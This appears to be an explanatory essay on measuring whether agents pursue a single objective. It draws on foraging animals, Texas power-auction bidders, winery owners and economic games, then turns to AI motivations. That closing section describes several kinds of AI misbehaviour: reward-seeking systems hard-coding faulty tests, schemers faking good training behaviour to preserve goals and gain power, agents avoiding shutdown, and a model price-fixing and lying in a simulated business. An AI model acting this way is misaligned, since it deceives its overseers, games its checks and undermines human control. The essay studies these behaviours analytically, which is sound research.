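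Another method uses how a group divides between two places. Abrahams and Dill (1989), in *A Determination of the Energetic Equivalence of the Risk of Predation*, gave ten guppies two feeders, one of them dangerous. They assumed the fish would follow an *ideal free distribution*, spreading out until none could do better by moving. With equal food and no danger, five fish would feed at each.

Suppose each feeder supplies 21 items an hour, and only three fish use the dangerous one. They get seven items each, while the seven fish at the safe feeder get three each. If no fish wants to move, the danger must be about as bad as losing four items an hour. To bring the group back to five at each feeder, an experimenter would have to give each fish at the dangerous feeder four more items an hour than the others get. That takes 20 extra items an hour, which nearly doubles the supply at that feeder.

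Abrahams and Dill tested male and female fish separately, with three levels of danger and three diet levels. Danger affected the females' choices most at the intermediate diet level, where it affected the males' least. A biologist who used one sex on one diet to estimate how much danger affects the fish's choices could therefore badly mispredict the other sex, or the same fish on a different diet.

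Moody, Houston and McNamara used models to criticise earlier measurements of this kind. One problem is that a fish may be safer in a larger group, because the predator may catch one of the others. If the danger to each guppy is inversely proportional to the number at the feeder, then with five there instead of three, the danger counts for 2.4 items an hour instead of four, and 12 extra items are enough instead of 20. Expectations also matter. In their models, more food at both places makes animals use the risky one more if their expectations of the future stay the same, but less if they expect the good conditions to last, because a well-fed future gives them more to lose by dying.

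The method also assumes that animals spread out ideally when they are safe, and it fails if they don't. Kennedy, Shave and colleagues (1994) avoided this assumption in *Quantifying the Effect of Predation Risk on Foraging Bullies*, a study of upland bullies, a small fish. They divided the food between two sites in five ratios, which let them separate the fish's tendency to avoid the predator's site from their response to the amount of food.

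### Can another objective explain any result?

Pierce and Ollason (1987) objected in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time* that researchers who have seen how an animal behaves can always find some objective that the behaviour serves perfectly. For example, if a bird stays at a feeding site longer than predicted, a biologist can always suggest that it was also avoiding a predator, saving effort or looking for a mate.

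One of their examples is a 1977 study of great tits by R. J. Cowie. The birds stayed in each patch for longer than the theorem predicted. The prediction fitted once Cowie allowed for the difference in energy used by searching and travelling, which he had at first ignored. Pierce and Ollason thought that he should have measured both energy uses experimentally before concluding that the birds foraged optimally. They compared such repairs to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to their model of the planets travelling around the earth. Adding enough circles made the predictions very accurate even though the model was wrong.

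Cowie's fit was weak evidence because different causes can lead to the same length of stay. A bird would stay 4.39 minutes with the hawk present, but also if flight took an extra 0.1 units of effort per minute. To tell which explanation is right, a biologist has to measure the effort or remove the hawk.

Pierce and Ollason also argued that if avoiding predators stops an animal from feeding as fast as it could, feeding must also stop it from being as safe as it could, so there is no reason to expect it to maximise either. They are right, but the energy model can still be useful for prediction. The bird with the cat doesn't maximise its energy gain, but it comes within 0.2 percent of the maximum.

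Researchers can also test a second objective by working out what it predicts before they look at the animal's choices. *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* (Nonacs and Dill, 1993) describes an experiment in which ant colonies chose between a safe patch with poorer food and a dangerous patch with richer food. A colony that maximised energy would always prefer the dangerous patch, and one that minimised deaths would always prefer the safe patch. A colony that maximised its growth would choose the dangerous patch only if the richer food produced enough extra young to make up for the workers that died.

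The researchers had measured separately how much young the colonies produced on each strength of food, so they could not adjust the growth model to fit the ants' choices. Differences in energy explained a statistically insignificant 8 percent of the variation in the colonies' use of the dangerous patch, while expected differences in growth explained 82 percent. The colonies used both patches equally at roughly the point where the extra growth made up for the deaths.

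One objective was enough to predict the colonies' choices in simpler tests. When the patches differed only in food, the colonies preferred the stronger food, and when they differed only in danger, they preferred the safer patch. The energy model failed when the better food was also more dangerous.

The ecologist Ward suggested that the ants were satisficing, because colonies on full-strength food grew no significantly faster than colonies on half-strength food. Nonacs and Dill replied that the ants still preferred the full-strength food when given a choice. They also objected that satisficing can explain anything unless someone specifies the minimum the animal is trying to reach. In some cases the minimum can be specified, as with the baker who needs 12 dollars for the rent.

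The simple model needs a fair test too. Pierce and Ollason warned that poor data are more likely to agree with a model, because the model's small errors don't show up in them. Suppose a biologist times birds at bushes with a cat underneath, and individual stays typically differ from the average by about a minute. An average over nine birds would typically be off by a third of a minute, which is as large as the cat's effect, so the biologist might well conclude that the energy model was enough. With 100 birds, the average would typically be off by only a tenth of a minute, and the difference between 4 minutes and 3.67 would probably show.

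## How well does one objective predict people and firms, and how is the error measured?

The profit model predicts that the kind baker will charge 6 dollars, but she charges 5. She still earns 94 percent of the maximum profit, or 15 dollars out of 16. Someone who thinks bakers maximise profit will probably quote the 94 percent, and a sceptic will quote the one-dollar error in the predicted price. Studies of people and firms differ in the same way, so their results are hard to compare without knowing what each one measured.

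### Share of the attainable profit

Economists can rarely calculate how much profit a firm could have made, because they don't know its costs. Instead, they usually assume that the firm maximises profit and infer its costs from its prices. An economist who did this with the kind baker would see her price of 5 dollars and attribute it to loaves that cost nothing to make, rather than to her kindness.

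The Texas electricity market allowed a proper test because the cost of running a power plant depends mostly on its fuel efficiency and the price of fuel, both of which are known. Firms there sell most of their power through private contracts, but the grid operator also holds an auction to cover last-minute gaps between supply and demand. Each firm submits a schedule of up to 40 steps, showing how much more or less it would produce at each price. Everyone then trades at the price where supply meets demand.

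Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, used each firm's costs and its rivals' actual bids to work out the schedule that would have earned it the most. They then calculated

**share achieved = (actual profit − profit from not bidding) / (highest possible profit − profit from not bidding)**.

A firm scores zero if it stays out of the auction and less than zero if it would have done better to stay out.

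The study covered weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003. Reliant, which owned 18 percent of the state's generating capacity, achieved $3,422 of a possible $4,333 an hour, or 79 percent. TXU, which was even larger, achieved 39 percent. More than half of the 35 firms achieved 15 percent or less, and two were below zero.

The weak performers mostly set prices that kept them out of the market. Guadalupe, a small seller, had a plant that could vary its output at a marginal cost of about $28 per megawatt-hour. In one auction it offered no extra power until the price reached $33 and wouldn't cut its output until the price fell to $11. At any price below $28, it would have saved money by producing less and buying the power it owed its customers. Guadalupe's share was 6 percent.

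The firms could have earned more using information available at the time. The grid operator published the combined bids two days after each auction, so a firm could have chosen its best schedule by assuming that its rivals would repeat their bids from three days earlier. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated that this simple rule would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for the best possible schedules.

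The same firms look much closer to maximizing profit when their contracts are included. The auction handled only 2 to 5 percent of the state's power, and a firm may have put its effort into its contracts. If every firm made as much as it could on its contracts, Guadalupe achieved 77 percent of its total potential profit and TXU 97 percent. These are upper limits, since Hortaçsu and Puller couldn't see the contract prices.

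A share of attainable profit therefore depends on which profits the researcher counts and what counts as zero. The kind baker's 94 percent is measured from the zero profit she would earn by closing the shop. If she could earn 12 dollars by renting the shop out, and that became the baseline, her share would be (15 − 12)/(16 − 12), or 75 percent.

### Another objective or less skill?

A low share shows that a firm missed out on profit, but not why. The managers may have wanted a quiet life, or a city-owned utility may have cared more about reliable service than about trading. Or the firm may have wanted profit but not known how to get it.

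Hortaçsu and Puller found little sign that ownership mattered. Among firms of similar size and technology, city-owned utilities achieved slightly higher shares than investor-owned ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Size mattered more, and among firms that did their own bidding, an extra 100 megawatts of potential sales was associated with a share about 9 percentage points higher. Hortaçsu and Puller attributed this to the cost of bidding well. One market participant told them that even a simple trading operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. A small firm that would gain less than this from better bids maximises its profit by bidding badly. The model is right about such a firm's objective but leaves out the cost of trading.

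Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) argued in a follow-up, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, that the potential gains were large enough to pay for a trading operation. They estimated that firms could earn $4.3 million to $37.4 million more a year than they would by bidding only to cover their contracts. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from one busy evening hour to the whole year.

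They explained the differences between firms with a *cognitive hierarchy*, a model in which players differ in how far ahead they think. A level-0 firm bids only to meet its contracts. A level-1 firm maximises its profit assuming that all its rivals are at level 0, a level-2 firm assumes that they are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. A level-1 firm wants profit as much as any other, but it underestimates how much power its rivals will offer. It therefore overestimates its influence on the price and asks too high a price.

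Hortaçsu and colleagues fitted this model to 12 firms in 99 auctions, letting a firm's likely level depend on its size. They estimated that the smallest firm had about a 50 percent chance of being at level 0. The model explained 67 percent of the variation in profits, compared with 49 percent for a model in which every firm responds as well as possible to its rivals' actual bids. They left a two-month shutdown of a nuclear generator out of the estimation, then used both models to predict profits during it. The first model explained 56 percent of the variation in that period and the second explained 25 percent. Firms whose trading staff had studied economics, business or finance tended to be at higher levels, although the researchers had to guess who those staff were from LinkedIn and similar sources.

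The shutdown also tested the firms' motives. With less nuclear power available, each remaining firm had more influence on the price, so a firm that maximised profit should have asked for a larger increase in price for each extra megawatt. The three largest firms did this, but the three smallest did not, even though they adjusted their bids when their own costs changed. The smallest firms evidently cared about money but seem not to have considered how a rival's shutdown affected them.

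This evidence favours limited skill, but it doesn't rule out another objective. Pakes (2017), discussing an early draft in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, noted that the analysis had to rely on detailed assumptions that nobody had tested before. One important assumption is how a level-0 firm bids. Hortaçsu and colleagues chose it partly because the firms with the lowest profits bid that way. An engineer who wanted to keep the plant running steadily, and disliked trading, would submit much the same bids as one who didn't know how to trade. Hortaçsu and colleagues considered technical limits, congested power lines and collusion as alternative explanations, but not such a preference. Perhaps the best evidence for limited skill is that several bidders told Hortaçsu and Puller they lacked the resources to check how well they had bid and found the researchers' analysis useful.

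The same confusion could arise with the baker. Suppose a second baker, in another village with the same demand, wants only profit but thinks that each extra dollar on the price loses her 1.67 sales, when it actually loses her one. She charges 5 dollars, just as the kind baker does, and sells the five loaves she expects to, so she never discovers her mistake. An economist could distinguish the two by showing them reliable records of sales at other prices. The mistaken baker would then raise her price to 6 dollars, while the kind one would keep hers at 5.

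Whatever the reason for the Texas firms' bids, they made meeting last-minute changes in demand cost 27 percent more than necessary in the auctions for which Hortaçsu and Puller had complete data, because firms with cheap plants bid too high for those plants to be used. About four-fifths of the excess came from the less sophisticated firms, and the rest came from six firms that were more successful and used their power over the price.

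### Asking the owners

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by measuring the second objective separately instead of inferring it from lost profit. Scott Morton and Podolny (2002), in *Love or Money?*, did this for California wineries. They asked owners why they were in the business and used the answers to score how much each owner cared about money and how much about making wine. About six in ten owners gave love of wine as a motive.

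Scott Morton and Podolny then compared these motives with the quality and price of the wineries' wine. Owners with strong non-financial motives were more likely to make high-quality wine than owners who cared mainly about profit, and they charged more for wine of a given quality.

A calculation shows how an owner's love of wine could affect quality. Suppose that a winery with quality q earns 10q − q² in profit, in thousands of dollars. Profit is highest at a quality of 5, where it is $25,000. If the owner also values each unit of quality as much as $2,000 of profit, she chooses a quality of 6 and earns $24,000. Her profit is only 4 percent below the maximum, but quality is 20 percent higher than the profit model predicts.

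The neglected objective in this industry also raised prices, whereas the baker's lowered hers, so the profit model can err in either direction.

Scott Morton and Podolny argued in a 1998 version of the study that the higher prices charged by owners who loved wine made competition easier for wineries run for profit. But so many of these owners wanted to make fine wine that they could also keep profit-seeking firms out of the top of the market. A model that treated every owner as a profit maximiser could therefore be wrong even about the owners who did maximise profit.

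Asking people about their motives has its own problems. An owner whose expensive wine has never made much money may prefer to say that he wasn't trying to make money. People who love wine may also know more about it, which would make high quality cheaper for them to produce. Some of the difference between the two kinds of owner would then come from skill after all, though this time the owners with the second objective would be more skilful.

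### Loss per player

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so nobody has to estimate a firm's costs. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games* (1997), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine calculated how much more money players could have made, given what the other players did. In the ultimatum game, where one player makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer, players made on average about 99 cents less than they could have, with 10 dollars at stake.

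The selfish model predicts that proposers will offer almost nothing, but Roth and colleagues found that they most often offered 40 to 50 percent.

To see how both can be true, imagine ten pairs of players in which every responder would refuse any offer below 4 dollars. Nine proposers offer 5 dollars and are accepted, and one offers 3 and is refused. The best offer is 4 dollars, which would leave the proposer with 6, so the nine lose 1 dollar each and the tenth loses 6. The responder who refuses loses 3 dollars. The losses total 18 dollars among 20 players, or 90 cents each. The average offer is 4.80 dollars, while the selfish model predicts 5 cents.

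The loss can be zero even when a responder's willingness to give up money for fairness determines the result, because she may never have to act on it. If she would refuse anything below 5 dollars and the proposer knows it, he offers 5 and she accepts. Neither could have earned more, given what the other was prepared to do.

For the baker acting alone, a small loss limits the error in the prediction, because she can't move far from 6 dollars without giving up noticeable profit. The ultimatum game has no such limit, because one player's willingness to accept a small loss can completely change what is best for the other. The loss per player measures how well each person did given everyone else's behaviour. Using the selfish model to predict everyone's behaviour at once is much harder, except where the rules limit the effect of refusals, as when several proposers compete.

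### Consistency

The measures so far start from a named objective, usually money. The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index, from 0 to 1, of how close someone's choices come to maximising any objective at all.

Suppose a student divides 60 tokens between herself and a partner in two tasks. In the first, a token is worth one point if she keeps it and two if she gives it away. In the second, these values are reversed. Her choices are:

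| | Tokens kept | Tokens given | Her points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 44 | 16 | 44 | 32 |
| Second task | 10 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

In the first task, she could have produced the second result, 20 points for herself and 50 for her partner, with only 45 tokens. She chose the first result instead, so she seems to prefer it. But in the second task, she could have produced the first result with 54 tokens, and she chose the second. No utility function in which more points are better can fit both choices exactly.

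The Afriat index measures how much waste one has to overlook to remove the contradiction. If the student doesn't notice savings of up to 6 tokens out of 60, her second choice no longer shows that she preferred its result, and the contradiction disappears. Overlooking 15 tokens in the first task would also remove it, but the index uses the smaller allowance, which is 10 percent, so her index is 0.9. Someone who never contradicts herself has an index of 1.

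Andreoni and Miller counted an index below 0.95 as a severe contradiction. Their study of giving showed that a high index means only that some utility function fits a student's choices, not that the student has a single objective. In the two tasks above, a student has an index of 1 whether they keep every token, always give both people 40 points, or give everything away.

A similar calculation can test a particular objective, such as the student caring only about her own points. In that case, she could have got her 20 points in the second task by keeping 10 tokens, so she would have wasted the other 50. The selfish objective therefore scores 10/60, or 0.17, while the best-fitting utility function scores 0.9. Most of the selfish model's failure comes from assuming the wrong objective, and only a little from her inconsistency. Yoram Halevy, Dotan Persitz and Lanny Zrill proposed a comparison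 of this kind in 2018.

A student could also easily pass the test by accident. In these two tasks, she contradicts herself only if she keeps more than 40 tokens in the first and gives away more than 40 in the second. If she picked each number at random, this would happen about one time in nine. A perfect score on two tasks is therefore weak evidence, so experimenters use more tasks.

### Completeness

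Even an excellent model will make errors if people behave unpredictably. In *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022), Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan suggested comparing a model with the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information:

**completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest possible error)**.

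The naive rule might be to predict the average every time. Completeness is zero for a model that does no better than this rule and 100 percent for one that captures everything predictable.

Suppose half the bakers in a region pay 2 dollars to make a loaf and half pay 4, and all of them have a w of 0.4. The low-cost bakers charge 5 dollars and the high-cost bakers charge 6.25. An economist who knows each baker's cost could in principle predict every price exactly, so the lowest possible error is zero. Predicting the average price of about 5.63 for every baker gives a mean squared error of 0.39. The profit model predicts 6 and 7 dollars, which gives a mean squared error of 0.78. Its completeness is therefore (0.39 − 0.78)/0.39, or −100 percent, although it correctly predicts that bakers with higher costs charge more.

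If the economist subtracts the best-fitting constant, about 88 cents, from every prediction, the error falls to 0.016 and completeness rises to 96 percent. Nearly all of the profit model's error therefore came from overpredicting by a constant amount, which Mill would have attributed to a disturbing cause.

Fudenberg and his coauthors tested several models of behaviour, including prospect theory, in which people can give small chances too much weight and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Prospect theory was about 95 percent complete in predicting how much money people thought a gamble was worth. Another formula using the same information could therefore improve those predictions only slightly.

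A model can be nearly complete even though it neglects an objective, if the data don't show which agents have that objective. Suppose that only half the bakers at each cost are kind, the others care only about profit, and the economist's data don't show which are which. The best prediction is then the average price at each cost. The profit model with a fitted constant comes close enough to that average to be 99 percent complete. Yet it is wrong about every baker by between 31 and 56 cents, because its price is too high for the kind ones and too low for the others. Differences in kindness count as unpredictable noise when completeness is calculated. If the economist found out which bakers lived among their customers, the lowest possible error might fall, and the same model would then be less complete.

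A model can also fit well because it is flexible enough to fit anything. If an economist picks a separate w for each baker, and allows it to be negative for bakers who like their customers to be worse off, the model can explain any price from zero to almost 10 dollars, so the fact that it explains a price of 5 dollars is no evidence for it. Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang proposed measuring this flexibility by fitting a model to artificial data. If it fits invented behaviour about as well as real behaviour, its success on the real data means little. They found that some models with only a few adjustable numbers were very flexible.

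The economist can make his model less flexible by holding w fixed. If a baker's price of 5 dollars implies a w of 0.4, he has to predict a price of 6.25 dollars when her cost rises to 4 dollars, and she could easily prove him wrong.

### Two bakers with the same price

Each measure gives different information about a neglected objective. The kind baker is again an example, as is the mistaken baker, who overestimates how many customers she would lose by charging more.

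| | Kind baker | Mistaken baker |
|---|---|---|
| Price when a loaf costs 2 dollars | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Share of attainable profit | 94% | 94% |
| Loss of profit | 1 dollar | 1 dollar |
| Price when a loaf costs 4 dollars | 6.25 | 6.00 |
| Contradictions between the two choices | none | none |
| Completeness of the profit model with a fitted constant | 96% | 100% |
| Price at a cost of 2 dollars after seeing reliable sales records | 5.00 | 6.00 |

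The share and the loss measure how much profit each baker gives up, but not whether she does so on purpose. A small loss also doesn't prove that a neglected objective is weak, since the responder who insisted on half the money lost nothing. Consistency doesn't show how many objectives a baker has, because choices that follow a fixed compromise between several objectives are as consistent as choices that pursue one. Completeness comes closest to distinguishing the two bakers, but only because the economist saw their prices at two different costs, and a few cents of ordinary variation would hide the difference. With the sales records, the bakers differ by a whole dollar, because the records correct one baker's mistake without changing the other's kindness.

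## Which single objective might describe an AI system, and why might the truth be a mixture?

The kind baker and the mistaken baker charge the same price until someone shows them reliable sales records. Similarly, AI systems with very different objectives can behave identically throughout training and behave differently only later, when people rely on them.

### How AI systems get their dispositions

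Most AI assistants begin as a *large language model*, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. A company first trains it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Predicting a story well requires some model of what its characters want, so the program learns to imitate many kinds of people. The company then trains it on conversations between a user and an assistant, so that it is more likely to give the kinds of replies people prefer. In *reinforcement learning*, the system also attempts tasks such as coding problems, and a person or program gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*. Training makes whatever led to high scores more common. The company chooses how to score the attempts, but it can't write an objective directly into the system, so researchers must infer the system's objectives from its training and behaviour.

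### Three candidates

Suppose one training task is to write a program that adds up a baker's orders, and the reward is the share of tests the program passes. One test is faulty because the total it requires for a particular order is 10 dollars too high. The system can pass this test only by adding a special rule for that order, which makes the program wrong.

A system that **seeks reward** will add the rule. What else it will do depends on how far ahead it looks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a system that cares only about its reward for the current *episode*, meaning the set of actions that share a score. If an episode lasts an hour, this system has no reason to follow a plan that would only bring it reward next month. Researchers usually assume that reward-seekers respond only to incentives that developers control, but Redwood Research has asked whether outsiders could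 influence them by promising to reward their actions later.

A system that **follows its instructions** will keep the total correct and report the faulty test, provided it understands what the user wants. It will earn less reward for doing so.

A system that **serves a long-term goal of its own** will add the rule, because high scores help it get through training with its goal intact. Researchers call such a system a *schemer*. Once people are using it, it may try to gain power to pursue that goal.

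Developers could try to tell a reward-seeker from a schemer with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They put the system in an isolated environment, truthfully tell it that it controls its own training there, and watch what it does. A reward-seeker should give itself the highest possible reward, even if this means the developers never release it. A schemer should behave well because it wants to be released. But a reward-seeker might not believe what it is told, and training a system to pass such tests may only teach it to distrust the developers.

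| The system's objective | Faulty test in training | Honest test | A chance to gain lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Adds the special rule | Gives itself the highest reward | Takes it if this raises its reward |
| Following instructions | Reports the fault | Leaves its reward alone | Declines, unless told to take it |
| A long-term goal | Adds the special rule | Leaves its reward alone | Takes it if success seems likely enough |

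Even if an AI system earns high rewards, reward may not be its objective. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, warns that an agent often doesn't adopt it, especially if the agent later works in conditions that differ from its training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set* as all goals consistent with the rewards in training. If a system never had a chance to change its own score during training, this set includes both goals that favour changing it and goals that don't. The paper assumes that the agent learns one goal from the set, and proves that it is then likely to avoid shutdown when a new situation gives it the choice. A researcher might therefore predict some behaviour without knowing the goal, but the proof doesn't cover an agent that has no single goal.

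Training might instead produce many habits that each apply in certain contexts. One habit might be to look up what a failed test expects, and another to agree with the user. Together they could earn as much reward as a deliberate attempt to maximise it, even if none of them involves the idea of reward. Researchers call this combination a *kludge*. In an honest test, where the situation is unfamiliar, an AI with these habits might not behave in any particular way.

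### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* to work out which motivations training is likely to produce. It treats a system as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, parts of its processing that influence what it does. A pattern could be a wish for reward or a habit of checking tests. The model then traces the consequences of each pattern's actions in a causal graph, which in simplified form looks like this:

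pattern → actions → passed tests → reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the released system → long-term consequences

The model assumes that a pattern is more likely to influence the released system if its actions in training help to bring this about. Three kinds of motivation do this equally well:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to influence the released system, or want something just before that in the chain, such as reward.
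- Schemers want a long-term consequence at the end of the chain, and they need influence to get it.
- Kludges pursue things near the start of the chain, such as passing tests or pleasing users, in a combination that happens to earn the most reward.

All three would add the special rule for the baker's order. Training selects only on behaviour, so it can't favour one over another when they act the same way. Which one emerges then depends on what Redwood Research calls "implicit priors", the other properties that make a motivation more or less likely to develop. A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage because training can strengthen it in every task. A schemer also has such a goal, but it has to keep working out that high scores serve its long-term plans. If this extra reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, the reasoning may fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

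A mixture of objectives could survive training. Suppose a system thinks about how its work will be scored in 1 percent of its attempts, and succeeds in 80 percent of those attempts and 50 percent of the others. If each round of training multiplies the odds that it thinks about scoring by the ratio of the success rates, 1.6, it will do so in more than half of its attempts after ten rounds. But suppose its ordinary coding habits improve, and after three rounds the other attempts also succeed 80 percent of the time. The ratio is then 1, so more training of the same kind will leave the system thinking about scoring in about 4 percent of its attempts.

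Training on more varied tasks could favour thinking about scores, since this might help in every task, while a coding habit helps only with code. But a system that wants a high score still has to learn how to write a program. If it needs nearly all the same skills with or without that wish, the wish may not make learning much easier.

A researcher who helped develop the model later stressed that a system's motivation matters even when every candidate motivation would produce the same behavior in training. People often see a system exploit faulty tests without asking why. If its goal is reward, a more capable version might find new ways to get it, including ways that harm people. If it only has a habit of exploiting faulty tests, it is less likely to carry out an unfamiliar plan.

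The author also accepted an objection that the model leaves out reflection. A system might notice that two of its habits conflict, decide which one it endorses, and act on that decision. The author thought reflection might even be the main cause of AI motivations. Systems that remember their work and communicate with one another could also develop new motivations after training, much as culture shapes human motives that natural selection alone can't explain.

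Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the unwanted motivations of current AI systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. This is a judgement about a trend and doesn't measure how much weight the systems give to reward.

### Predicting from a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) predicts an AI assistant's behaviour from the traits of its character, much as a reader can predict what a character in a novel will do. In this view, a language model learns to simulate many characters by learning to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with this character.

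This model and the behavioural selection model can make different predictions about the same training. Suppose the system adds the special rule for the baker's order without telling anyone, and training rewards it. The behavioural selection model's prediction depends on which patterns led to the reward. For Marks and colleagues, it depends on what sort of assistant would do such a thing. That might be a careless or dishonest one, in which case the training could also make the system less honest about medicine. If the user had explicitly asked for a program that passed every test, even the faulty one, the same rule would only suggest an obedient assistant.

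Experiments support this reasoning. When researchers trained language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also began expressing a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the requests asked for insecure code, even though the code was the same.

Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that would not obviously have earned reward in training. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. This is hard to explain if the system pursues only reward, but makes sense if it is imitating how a person would react. Human-like language alone is weaker evidence, since any system that learned from human writing might use it.

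Both models can be partly right. The learned characters may determine which patterns a system starts with, such as thinking about scoring in 1 percent of attempts, and rewards may determine which of those patterns become more common.

The Assistant can have several objectives, as a person can. In a simulation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. Claude models also refuse many harmful requests, so someone who saw only this simulation might mistake the model for a profit maximiser.

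Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character explains all of the system's behavior. At one extreme, the language model might have goals of its own and only play the Assistant. At the other, it might have no goals and simply run the character, as an operating system runs a program. In between, it might have a simple way of choosing which character to play. For example, if a company trained it to hold users' attention, it might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention. The system as a whole would then act to hold attention even if none of its characters cared about doing so.

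Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a dice problem, and tails meant it would work out how to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude preferred, while the version from before assistant training gave each outcome a probability of about half. Since the model was writing the user's words, the Assistant's preferences seem to affect more than what the Assistant says. The whole model may have acquired these preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters the model writes.

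### Does competence lead to a single objective?

Some researchers expect capable agents to act more and more as though they were maximising one utility function. Levine bases a version of this argument on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns choices between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it has four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences never go round in a circle. Small changes in probability never abruptly reverse them. Finally, if the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. An agent that meets these conditions has a utility function u such that it likes L at least as much as M exactly when

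Σ L(o)u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)u(o),

where L(o) and M(o) are the probabilities of outcome o.

An agent that violates the conditions may lose money. Suppose an AI system buys equipment for a bakery. It prefers oven A to oven B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any oven for one it prefers. If it starts with A, a dealer can charge it to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The bakery ends up with the same oven and 3 dollars less. Competition could therefore favour systems with consistent preferences, even if nobody designed them that way.

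The pressure can also affect how a system combines its objectives. A system might spend up to 100 dollars to prevent an error in one project but only 10 dollars to prevent an equally harmful error in another. If it let through one error that costs 100 dollars to prevent, it could use the money to prevent nine errors in the second project at 11 dollars each. A system that noticed this would do better to give equally harmful errors the same weight in both projects.

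But it would still care about both errors and money. The argument gives a reason to expect stable weights, like the kind baker's, but not to expect all but one of them to be zero. The utility function can also be as complicated as the agent's behaviour. If the outcomes in the theorem are complete histories of what the agent sees and does, one function could favour honesty in medical conversations, speed in coding and flattery on Fridays. Competition also removes only inconsistencies that harm the agent, so a habit that no dealer can exploit may survive.

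### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers could instead ask how well a particular objective predicts what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. They start with a utility function and predict how agents would behave if they pursued it with varying degrees of competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of each action is proportional to

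exp(β × expected utility of the action).

When β is zero, the agent chooses at random. As β increases, it chooses the best action more reliably. The measure uses whichever β best fits the agent's behaviour and compares that prediction with a random guess. With n possible actions,

goal-directedness = average log of the probability predicted for the action taken + log n.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting prediction gives that action a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then −0.50. Random guessing would give −log 2, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69,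 because the measure is of how well the objective predicts behaviour, whether the mouse pursues the cheese or avoids it.

A score of 0.19 could mean that the mouse is careless or that the model has left out an objective. Suppose the mouse avoids the cheese only when it smells a cat there, which happens 20 percent of the time. A utility function that includes both cheese and safety would then predict every move, and the score would rise to 0.69. A low score for one objective therefore doesn't show that a system lacks goals.

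The score also depends on how difficult the objective is. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that had to reach a goal on a 4-by-10 grid while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to longer strips, the best possible agent scored lower because more ways of moving would have succeeded. But that agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares still predicted its moves well. The objective that best predicts an agent's behaviour may therefore be narrower than the one it was given.

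A system's goal-directedness score depends on what is measured, and it can change when the system's situation does. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly directed towards its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Researchers could replace the cheese with other food, but they could always divide the goal more finely. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move also depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude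 that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Looking inside a system may not settle which objective it has, since different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify the task from a network's internal numbers. These programs did no better than chance. This result shows how hard the problem can be, but the networks only sorted data points into categories, and another way of examining them might have worked.

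The objection is less damaging for prediction than it sounds. MacDermott and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict it. They also say that their score measures evidence of goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean that researchers measured the wrong things. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings. A researcher can predict that the mouse will go left today without knowing whether it wants cheese in particular or any food, but would need to know this to predict what it will do tomorrow if the food is bread.

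### Objectives that are cheap to satisfy

An objective can also stop affecting most choices because the agent already has enough of what it wants. The baker who needs 12 dollars for the rent charges 4 dollars a loaf. If a neighbour paid her rent, she could lower her price to 2 dollars without losing money, and an observer would see little sign that she had ever needed a profit.

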